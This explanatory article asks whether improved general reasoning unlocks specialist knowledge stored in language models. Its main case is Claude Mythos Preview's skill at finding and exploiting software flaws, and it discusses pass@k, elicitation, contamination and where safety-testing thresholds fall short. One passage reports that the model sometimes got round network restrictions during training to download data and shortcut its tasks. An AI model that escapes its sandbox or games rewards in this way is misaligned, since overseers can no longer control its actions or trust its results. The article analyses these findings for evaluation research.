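# Can better general reasoning unlock specialist knowledge that language models already hold?

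## What models store, what reasoning training adds, and how capability is tested

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast amount of text to produce text, including answers, essays and working software. Companies build the best-known models to be general rather than teaching them one profession after another, but a new model sometimes turns out to be good at a specialist's job.

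Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a well-documented case. It can search large programs for unreported security flaws and can often write the code that exploits them. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model and says it did not explicitly train the model for this work. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and found a clear improvement over earlier models. When testers gave the model network access and directed it to attack, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises. Biology may offer a second case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code.

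One explanation, the unlocking account, is that such a model learned the relevant knowledge long before, from ordinary text about software flaws or proteins, but could not use it until its general reasoning and its ability to work alone improved. Another, the targeted-training account, is that the model's specialist ability comes mainly from training on the field's own tasks or data. Choosing between them requires some understanding of what each stage of training can change in a model and what the tests measure.

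### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right word slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, this stores facts and know-how in the weights. Research papers call this stored knowledge "parametric knowledge", as distinct from anything the model reads in a prompt or looks up. Outsiders rarely learn exactly what the training data contained. *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's documentation, lists Mythos Preview's training data as public internet data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data (computer-generated text). These categories could include a good deal of specialist material.

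Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Its simplest form is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds, but with enough data from one field it can also store new knowledge and turn a generalist into a specialist. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example. The team started from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which could already write simple programs although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to. GPT-3 solved none of 164 new programming problems. After fine-tuning on 159 gigabytes of Python code, the new model, Codex, solved 28.8% at the first attempt. Surprisingly, starting from a model that had already learned general language sped up training but didn't improve the final result. Chen and colleagues suspected that this was because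 the code dataset was so large. OpenAI later took a similar approach in biology with GPT-4b micro, which it trained on proteins together with information about their evolution and function.

Reasoning training is also post-training, but the model learns from a different signal. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer, writes out its thinking (the reasoning trace) and then gives its answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution, or runs tests on it if it is code, and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An algorithm then adjusts the weights using only the model's own attempts, making the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely.

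This restricts what reasoning training can easily add. Suppose an old car starts well, dies after twenty minutes on the road, and starts again once it has cooled down. The cause is a failing ignition coil, the part that supplies the high voltage for the spark. If a model's training data didn't include this fact and the model never guesses it, every answer scores 0, and those scores don't reveal the right diagnosis. If the model gives that diagnosis one time in twenty, the correct answer scores 1 and training makes it more likely. So reasoning training should be much better at changing how a model recalls and uses its knowledge than at adding new facts.

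The distinction between reasoning training and targeted training is not always clear, though. If the practice problems came from a garage, reasoning training would itself be targeted training. Long practice might also teach a model procedures that no pretraining text spelled out. Researchers dispute how much reinforcement learning adds, and Yue and colleagues argue that current methods mostly increase the frequency of good answers the model could already produce. Researchers also disagree about what reasoning traces are. The science journalist John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes them as "streams of synthetic text" that come before an answer, and says the science is far from settled.

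### Having knowledge, recalling it and combining it

A mechanic diagnosing the stalling car first needs to know that a weak coil can fail when hot and recover as it cools. The mechanic also needs to know that petrol can boil in the fuel line on a hot day, which produces nearly the same symptom.

The mechanic must then recall these facts at the right moment. The owner says "it dies after twenty minutes" and does not mention coils. An apprentice may correctly answer the exam question "What can heat do to a failing coil?" and still not think of the coil when diagnosing this car.

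Combining comes last. The mechanic drives the car until it stalls, then checks for a spark before the engine cools. There is none, so the mechanic leaves the fuel line for later, replaces the coil, and drives the car again. If the engine dies again, the mechanic next suspects the condenser, a small part of the same circuit. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so a careless early check can waste the afternoon.

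A model can fail at any of these points, and a plain test score can't be used to tell which. For better reasoning to have unlocked knowledge, the older model must already have held that knowledge, and the improvement must have come from better recall, better combination, or both. If the older model lacked the facts, better reasoning could not have unlocked them, although it might still have helped the newer model work them out or look them up.

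Some experiments can separate the knowledge a model stores from its ability to retrieve and combine that knowledge. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models whose reasoning trace can be turned on or off. The weights, and therefore the stored knowledge, are the same in both settings, so a difference in scores has to come from how the model retrieves that knowledge. They also asked mostly questions that depend on a single fact (903 of the 1,000 in one of their two test sets), which leaves little to combine. Evaluators of finished products separate the same things more roughly. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, gives results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) for sets of knowledge questions and, separately, for whole tasks such as reproducing published AI tools for biology.

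### Counting repeated attempts

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model may answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on another. Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that a single answer is correct. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

The obvious way to measure it is to sample k answers and see whether any is right, but the result jumps about a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues gave a steadier estimate, which is now standard. Sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

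pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible set of k answers from the n in hand, and the top counts the sets that contain only wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the share of draws that miss completely, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. For a whole benchmark, one averages over the problems.

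Suppose someone describes the stalling car to a model ten times, and two replies correctly identify the coil as the cause. Then n = 10 and c = 2.

- For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − C(8, 1)/C(10, 1) = 1 − 8/10 = 0.20.
- For k = 5, it is 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

Chen and colleagues show that the simpler method of computing 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 from the 20% success rate is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that for their own formula, the samples must be independent and n should be reasonably large relative to k. Ten samples keep the arithmetic easy but give an unreliable estimate. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

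The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can reveal abilities that a model rarely shows. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. One problem asked for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters, and about one attempt in 200 passed the tests. At that rate, a hundred attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success. Code that passes a set of tests is hard to produce by luck, so something in the weights evidently supported a correct solution, even though it rarely appeared. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) calls this "latent ability". Under the unlocking account, an older model should have abilities like this that are present but unreliable.

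The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with two solvers and three problems. The first solver succeeds on the problems with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single attempt, the first leads by 53% to 13%. After twenty attempts per problem, the second leads by roughly 84% to 67%, because it has at least a 5% chance per attempt on all three.

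A high pass@k is far from a usable skill, because someone still has to pick out the right answer. A version of Codex with further fine-tuning produced at least one working program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues used the model's own probabilities to choose one sample per problem, without running the tests, the chosen program worked for 44.5%.

Luck can also produce a high pass@k on multiple-choice tests, so a high score means very little by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 samples are correct, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94. A program that picks randomly among four options would get about the same scores. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses a simple correction for guessing, which assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly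 among the options. If the model knows a share K of the answers and the chance rate is g, its accuracy is K + (1−K)g. With four options, an accuracy of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers and guessing another 10% correctly. Real models may well guess less evenly.

A model is less likely to get an open-ended question right by luck, but it can still reason badly and reach the right number. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on maths problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. Before any reasoning training, their model solved 25 such problems in a set of school-level questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound from start to finish. On harder competition problems, the same was true for five out of six, after they set aside one unclear case. So the model could solve most of these problems with sound reasoning, at least in these small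 samples.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) keeps the formula but counts an answer in c only if its reasoning is also correct. If one of the two replies that blamed the coil used faulty reasoning, c drops to 1 and pass@5 falls from 0.78 to 0.50. A simpler precaution is to keep k modest. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32. Its reason is that a very large k makes it more likely that flawed reasoning will produce the right answer by chance. Yue and colleagues use values as high as 1,024, though they acknowledge that with an astronomically large k even random text would eventually contain a correct solution.

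### Agents, elicitation and contamination

Many specialist jobs take more than one reply, so evaluators test the model on them as an agent that works through a task over many steps, uses tools such as a command line, and responds to the results. Since 2023, AISI's cybersecurity tests have moved from questions in a chat window to set puzzles and then to simulated attacks with many linked steps. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that the model found new flaws as an agent "with minimal human steering". Such a result depends on having, recalling and combining knowledge, so it is not enough to show which of these improved.

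A score also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools or light training. Even small settings matter. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best amount of randomness in choosing words was four times as high for pass@100 as for pass@1. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". The Mythos Preview system card, by contrast, calls the results of outside cybersecurity testers a lower bound, because the model's performance was still rising when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. It is generally safer to treat a score as a lower bound, because even at the highest reasoning effort, a better prompt or a longer run may still improve it.

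Refusals can also hide knowledge. In one round of biology tests by SecureBio, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined between 35% and 90% of the questions, but scored higher on those they answered than the newer, unreleased model under test. The questions they answered may have been easier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio ran its tests with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. "Eliciting latent knowledge" refers to the separate problem of getting a model to report honestly what it knows.

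Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, by contrast inflates scores. Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 of their problems by hand because Codex was trained on a large part of the code-sharing site GitHub, where more than ten public collections already held solutions to problems from one popular contest site. More recently, OpenAI cautioned that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks in its protein-design work, according to the Japanese news site oaoage (2026).

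Contamination especially complicates tests of the unlocking account, because a memorised answer is also stored knowledge. If an owners' forum once discussed this car, with the same symptoms and the same cure, a model may name the coil because it has retained that thread. Better reasoning might even help the model retrieve it. Testing for this requires a different car, with a fault that nobody has written up.

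## The case that better reasoning unlocks knowledge already stored

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its security researchers wrote in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have its security skills (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They described the skills as "a downstream consequence" of the model's broader progress in coding, reasoning and working on its own. They added that the same improvements that made it better at repairing security flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

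The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training. Practice at writing and repairing code may well include repairing security flaws, which would teach a model something about how those flaws work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary of the release, dropped "explicitly" and reported that Anthropic "didn't train" the model on security-related tasks, which is a much stronger claim. Outsiders can't easily check what the training included, because Anthropic mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" in the model's system card but does not list the tasks. It credits the unusually large jump in general ability to advances by its human researchers, and it has shared further details only with outside reviewers.

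Carlini and colleagues also don't mention stored knowledge in their explanation. The unlocking account adds the premise that the model already had the knowledge its better reasoning used.

It is natural to assume that the model already held the relevant knowledge, because exploiting a flaw takes more than cleverness. One of its attacks, on the operating system FreeBSD, used return-oriented programming, in which an attacker links together fragments of code already in the target's memory because they can't insert new code. Security researchers have written about this technique for nearly two decades. In Anthropic's tests, the model had no internet access, and the prompt was little more than a request to find a flaw. So unless the model reinvented the technique, the knowledge came from its weights. It is unclear which stage of training put it there.

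### The argument in steps

The full argument has four premises and a conclusion, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Pretraining covers the specialist literature. To confirm this, someone has to inspect the training data, and companies rarely allow it. The growth of specialist text is easiest to see in mathematics. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, point out that Meta trained its Llama 2 model on 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of every kind, and Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone.

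2. Models store much of that literature. A fact can appear in the training text and leave no usable trace, so the best evidence comes from tests that make recall as easy as possible. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave models a Wikipedia passage up to the point where a fact appears and asked for the fact. By this measure, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because developers probably give it priority in training. An obscure report on a browser flaw may fare worse, and the know-how for writing an exploit doesn't fit into one missing phrase.

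3. Earlier models failed because they could not recall this knowledge, reason with it or keep going for long enough. The evidence would be an older model that correctly answers direct questions about each part of a task and still fails the task. Testers could then put all the relevant facts in the prompt. If the model now succeeds, its reasoning was good enough and the trouble lay in having or recalling the facts. If it still fails, the trouble lies in reasoning or persistence.

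4. Recall, reasoning and persistence then improved in general. This calls for gains on tasks that have nothing to do with the specialism. A model that improved only at security tasks would point to security training.

5. The specialist skill appeared as a result. All four premises could be true of a model that nevertheless owed its skill to practice in the field, and Beren Millidge argues in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic had turned its reinforcement learning on cybersecurity. The cleanest test would start with two copies of one pretrained model, give both the same general reasoning training and add security tasks for only one. If the other copy could hack nearly as well, that would be strong support for the unlocking account. Only a developer could run this comparison on a model like Mythos Preview.

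### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mostly teaches the model which format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quotes this definition but objects that terms in it such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" lack precise meanings.

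Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis and judged it "at best, an over-simplification". A handful of examples was enough to set a model's style, but scores on maths and on questions that require linking several facts kept rising as the team added examples. That is hard to reconcile with a hypothesis about style, but it is easily compatible with the unlocking account, which requires reasoning to improve after pretraining. The team also found that suitable post-training made models much better at taking in new knowledge, which fits the targeted-training account better than the unlocking account.

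Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put numbers on a broader idea. They surveyed "post-training enhancements", techniques that improve a model after its initial training. These include better prompts, access to tools, fine-tuning on better data, ways of choosing among several answers, and scaffolding, which is software that organises the model's work. Other researchers had measured these techniques on many different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a score p, and an enhancement raises this to p*. Let C′ be the amount of computing that training would need to reach p* without the enhancement. Then

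compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Not all of these gains come from unlocking stored knowledge. Toolformer, a fairly small model with tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute, but a search engine supplies facts from outside. Google's Minerva became much better at maths and science after fine-tuning on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, and it presumably learned something from them. Chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages a model to work through a problem step by step, is a clearer example of unlocking because it changes no weights and brings in hardly any outside information. Davidson and colleagues estimate that on many benchmarks it helps as much as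 a more than ninefold increase in training compute. They warn that this is an overestimate, because the large model in the comparison had too little training for its size. Data from other models gave much lower figures.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) called the idea "unhobbling" in *Situational Awareness*. He compared early language models to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. His best example came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. With pretraining alone, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of METR's agent tasks. With the post-training it had at release, it reached 20%, and with better post-training, tools and scaffolding, nearly 40%. All three versions started from the same pretrained model, so a bigger pretraining run can't explain the rise. Post-training on similar tasks might explain part of it.

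Aschenbrenner expected the next large gains to come from letting models think for longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to several months. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to close this gap, because "the model already has most of the raw capabilities". But he noted that the internet contains very few records of everything a person thought during a month of work on one project, so models would need a new kind of training to learn to work that way. This qualifies the unlocking account, because even if pretraining may supply the security knowledge, much of the ability to persist at a long project has to come from other training.

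### Who has argued for it since

Ye and colleagues stated this account most explicitly in February 2025. They proposed that in models "where domain knowledge has been comprehensively encoded during pre-training", a small number of carefully built demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning. To test this, they selected 817 hard and varied maths problems from a pool of tens of millions and fine-tuned a model on them, with detailed solutions. The model scored 57.1% on AIME, a difficult American school maths competition. Earlier fine-tuned models had scored 6.5% after training on about a hundred times as much data.

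A model seems unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 817 examples, so it probably held most of the knowledge already. However, Ye and colleagues attribute their success partly to "specialized pre-training" rich in mathematical text. Developers had, in effect, already tailored pretraining to mathematics. The result therefore depended on both the targeted data, which stored the knowledge, and a little reasoning practice, which made it usable.

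A few months before Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concluded in *Import AI 438* that current AI systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear". He was discussing a hacking test of ARTEMIS, scaffolding that sets up a supervisor with any number of sub-agents and a separate module for sorting their findings. Researchers tested it on a university network of about 8,000 machines, alongside ten human professionals and several existing AI agents, and it performed about as well as the professionals.

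Three of the rival agents found nothing, but two of those had refused the task, so their scores are little evidence of their ability. Clark also credits better organisation rather than better reasoning. This is still useful evidence for the unlocking account, because if outside software can supply the planning and persistence that a model lacks, a later model that plans and persists unaided should show the same skill.

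Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, reach a similar view from studying simple facts. They expect future gains to depend less on larger models and more on methods that "improve how models utilize what they already encode". Popular retellings tend to leave out this existing knowledge. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, for example, describes the dangerous skills as having "come along for the ride somewhat incidentally" as Anthropic made its model smarter and better at coding. That may be true, but it doesn't explain where the knowledge came from.

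### What should happen if it is right

If better general reasoning is driving the gains, models should improve in many fields at about the same time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows signs of this. Between 2023 and 2025, the best models went from completing apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks to completing expert-level ones. Models also came to outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%.

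The rates of improvement are similar too, at least in neighbouring fields. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in experts' working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months in cybersecurity. METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months in software engineering. But hacking and programming overlap heavily, and companies may simply have trained for many fields at once, so a simultaneous rise is only modest evidence.

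If better reasoning unlocks stored knowledge, it should help most in fields with a large public literature, such as software security. It should help little with laboratory techniques that scientists teach one another in person, or with machines whose manuals were never made public. Targeted training could work even without a public literature, in any field where a developer has private data or good practice tasks.

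Older models should also be able to do parts of a task they can't complete. Anthropic saw a hint of this when it gave several models a collection of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to build a working attack. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, seemed to pick out the same two promising flaws as Mythos Preview but couldn't turn them into an attack. It did better when the testers removed those two flaws, perhaps because it then explored the others more thoroughly. Anthropic offers this as a hypothesis after reading a few transcripts.

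If an older model holds the knowledge, it should also succeed outright occasionally. Opus 4.6, another of Anthropic's earlier models, wrote working Firefox exploits twice in several hundred attempts, which is hard to explain if it lacked the knowledge to do so.

### What it would mean for safety testing

If the unlocking account is right, a near-zero score on a test of writing exploits is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because poor recall or a tendency to give up early would produce the same score. The next round of general training could then unintentionally make the knowledge usable. Testers could check for this by asking the model direct questions about each part of the task. If the model answered well but still failed the whole task, that would be an early warning.

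Developers would also need to test a model again in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology after any substantial upgrade to its reasoning or autonomy, even if they had changed nothing specific to those fields. An update to an existing model can be such an upgrade. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model's weights. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

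Repeating the old tests may not be enough. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the newest models' reasoning and agentic abilities are outpacing tests built around isolated tasks. AISI has this problem with its own shorter cybersecurity tasks. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, but acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a task length.

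In 2023, Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers test models with the best enhancements available, treat the results as a lower bound, and leave a safety buffer so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level the developers consider dangerous. As an example, they cited Anthropic's approach at the time, in which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

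Such a buffer works well when a skill improves gradually. But if a model already has the knowledge and lacks only one general ability, a single upgrade may take the skill past the buffer. Opus 4.6 succeeded on the Firefox exploits around 1% of the time or less, so a 10% rule would have given no warning before Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

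## The rival explanations: targeted training, new data, more search and memorised answers

The rise from two working Firefox exploits to 181 could mean that better reasoning unlocked knowledge the older model already held, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic could have trained the newer model at hacking, given it more text about security, or let it work longer on each attempt. On some tests, a model may have remembered the answer.

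### Practice at the task itself

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for targeted training as the explanation in April 2026, soon after the announcement. He suspected that Mythos Preview was the first model any company had seriously trained with reinforcement learning for cyberattack and defence.

Millidge's rule of thumb is that bigger pretraining runs tend to make a model somewhat better at everything, so when one skill improves much more than the rest, the developer has usually built practice tasks for it. He says this had already happened with competition maths and programming, and with agents that write software.

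Security is also almost ideal for such practice. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score attempts, and checking that an attack has worked is far easier than devising one. In Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, the model must read a secret and copy it to another directory, which a program can easily confirm. Free software provides an enormous variety of targets. Anthropic also already had much of the infrastructure, including sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can run code), because it trains its models heavily in software engineering. Millidge guesses that Anthropic could have turned its existing safety tests for hacking into practice tasks without much trouble.

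Millidge's last argument is that the pattern of gains fits his explanation. In Anthropic's published scores, he saw huge gains in security, substantial ones in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas, with rival models still ahead in some. He attributed the broad, modest gains to a larger pretrained model and the huge gains in security to new practice tasks. Mythos Preview also showed an odd jump in its ability to trace routes through a network of random codes spread across a very long prompt. Millidge thought Anthropic had probably trained it on similar puzzles, though some people credited a new model design.

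At least one very large gain came outside security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, the model scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where Opus 4.6 had scored 42.3%. Millidge could reply that companies also train heavily on maths, which is true, but then the pattern no longer singles out security. The size of a gain also depends on how much room for improvement a test leaves. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%, which means the model failed about two-thirds less often. The older model scored close to zero on a test of writing exploits, so there was room for a much larger rise.

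Sceptics of the Mythos leap point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which soon matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Security skill may come with general progress, which The Decoder reports is AISI's view, or both companies may have trained for it. Testing the finished models doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't reveal which tasks they were trained on.

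Millidge calls his argument highly speculative and says he has no inside information. He agrees with much of the unlocking account, because he thinks models have a great deal of unused capacity, but he disagrees about what draws it out. He thinks developers mostly lack good practice tasks and enough worked examples to get a model its first successes. He therefore expects that other developers, including open-source ones, could bring existing models close to Mythos Preview's level within about a year. If they did this with security practice alone, on models with much weaker general reasoning, it would be strong evidence for his view.

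### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic's statement that it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview for security may not contradict Millidge, though it seems to. The company may mean only that it gave security no more attention than usual, and that its usual training, at a larger scale, produced the jump. That training could still include plenty of security tasks. Similar statements about mathematics can be read the same way. When OpenAI credits a striking result to a general model rather than one specialised for maths, the model may still have been trained on maths problems.

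There are good reasons to suspect that Mythos Preview's training included security work. In 2025, a small research team at Anthropic worked on making an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, better at finding flaws in code, patching them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation. By January 2026, Anthropic was recruiting for a "Cybersecurity RL" (reinforcement learning) team. A copy of the advert shows that Anthropic wanted engineers to build training environments and deliver their work "into production training runs". That team's stated purpose was defensive, but attackers also have to find a flaw before they can exploit it. This evidence doesn't show how much security practice Mythos Preview received.

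Anthropic's wording also varies from model to model:

- For Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, ITPro quotes the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" security skills during training.
- Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities".
- In July 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* went further, stating that the company had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8.
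- In the system card for the same model, Anthropic uses the milder phrase "did not deliberately train".

These phrases mean different things. A developer could include thousands of security tasks in training and still truthfully say that it had not optimised the model for security. "Intentionally avoided" rules out much more. It also suggests that security tasks might otherwise have been included, since a developer has little reason to avoid something it would never have done.

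A model can also practise skills that its training tasks weren't designed to teach. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes got round network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut through its task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, which would be 10,000 successes if training ran to a hundred million episodes, a rough outside guess. Where a shortcut earned a reward, training would have reinforced hacking even though the task was unrelated. It is unclear how much the model learned from this, because it may have used the same few simple tricks repeatedly.

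Companies can also make mistakes about their own training data. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its system card for Opus 4.5, which had wrongly stated that the company trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. The company had also trained on the public test puzzles. The scores in the card came from a separate set that it had not trained on, so the mistake didn't inflate them.

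A company's statement about what it "explicitly" trained is therefore weak evidence for the unlocking account, because it could be true even if security practice produced most of the improvement. It is also weak evidence against that account, because suspicious wording doesn't show that the practice took place, and a company that wants to protect its methods has reason to be vague either way.

### New text about the field

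The older models may not have known enough. If a developer added security manuals, reports of past flaws or annotated exploits to the pretraining data, the next model would have knowledge that its predecessor lacked. Codex is a precedent, since it became a capable programmer only after further training on a huge amount of code.

This could plausibly happen again in security. Researchers publish new techniques all the time, so a model with a later training cut-off can learn methods that nobody had written down when its predecessor was trained. Developers can also generate text themselves. Anthropic uses synthetic data, which could include thousands of explanations of an obscure technique that originally appeared in a single conference talk. But the company doesn't say how much of this data concerns security, and no public evidence links the leap in Mythos Preview to new text.

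The newer model may also have retained more from much the same text. Millidge suspects that Mythos Preview has more than ten trillion weights, which would make it unusually large, and larger models generally remember more rare facts. In that case, the older model would have been trained on text containing the knowledge but never stored it in a usable form. That would count against the unlocking account as much as missing text would.

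### More attempts and more money

A model that rarely succeeds can still produce impressive results if someone runs it often enough. The public then hears about the discovery but not the failed runs.

Anthropic searched in roughly this way. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

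Search works especially well in security because software can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic mostly looked for flaws that make a program misuse its memory, and a standard tool detects such misuse. Using the older Opus 4.6, the team reported 112 flaws in Firefox to the browser's developers, and all were real. So an older model with enough runs and a good checker could already find real flaws.

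Using more tokens within a single run can also improve results. Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports Drew Breunig's observation that Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests the more tokens it used. If developers and testers now routinely allow much longer runs than they did two years ago, part of the apparent improvement in models comes from the longer runs.

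More search can't easily explain the whole improvement, though. Anthropic also ran each model once from each of the same starting points, and Mythos Preview still got much further than Opus 4.6. This comparison is imperfect, because a newer model may do far more work in one run than an older one.

### Answers the model has seen before

Many security tests use flaws that someone has already found, explained and fixed. A model that has read the explanation can reproduce the attack without being able to discover a similar one. Its reasoning trace may still look like an investigation, because a model can write plausible hypotheses and checks that lead to an answer it already has.

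The risk that a model has memorised the answers also grows as a test ages. Mozilla had patched the flaws in Anthropic's Firefox test by April 2026, and anyone could read the fixes because Firefox's source code is public. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same test that July. The model's training data runs to May 2026, so it could have included material about those flaws that did not exist when Opus 4.6 first found them.

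Carlini and colleagues chose to look for previously unknown flaws largely because, they argue, a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. That rules out a copied answer, but a model may still have memorised the general pattern. They found one such flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. FFmpeg uses the number 65,535 to mark parts of a picture that don't yet belong to any section. An attacker can build a picture with so many sections that a real one gets that number, and the program then confuses it with the empty marker. Programmers have made mistakes like this for decades, and the model had probably read about many of them.

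Recognising an old mistake in unfamiliar code is still a skill, and human experts do much the same. It is also how a model would use stored knowledge if the unlocking account is right. Memorisation is a rival explanation only when the model has retained the answer to the particular test. Private tests help to rule this out. The security company Irregular, for example, built its simulated attacks from scratch and keeps them secret. In Anthropic's results on nine of them, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 beat both. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this ranking.

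### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each rival predicts something that the unlocking account doesn't:

| Rival explanation | What should happen if it is right | What the unlocking account predicts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | A model with only general reasoning training stays poor at the specialist task | That model improves nearly as much as one with specialist practice |
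| Usual training at a larger scale | Removing the field's tasks from the usual mix removes most of the gain | Removing them makes little difference |
| New specialist text, or better retention of it | The older model can't give the relevant facts even in answer to direct, easy questions | The older model gives the facts but fails the whole task |
| More search | The older model catches up when it gets the same budget | The newer model stays ahead at every equal budget |
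| Memorised answers | Scores collapse on new problems, or when testers change details that alter the answer | Scores hold up on new problems of similar difficulty |

Outsiders can run the last three tests, at least roughly, but they have to be careful about what counts as an equal budget. Matching models on attempts, tokens or money can give three different rankings, because models differ in price and in how much they write. It would be best to plot each model's success against its spending. If the older model's curve flattens early, more search won't close the gap.

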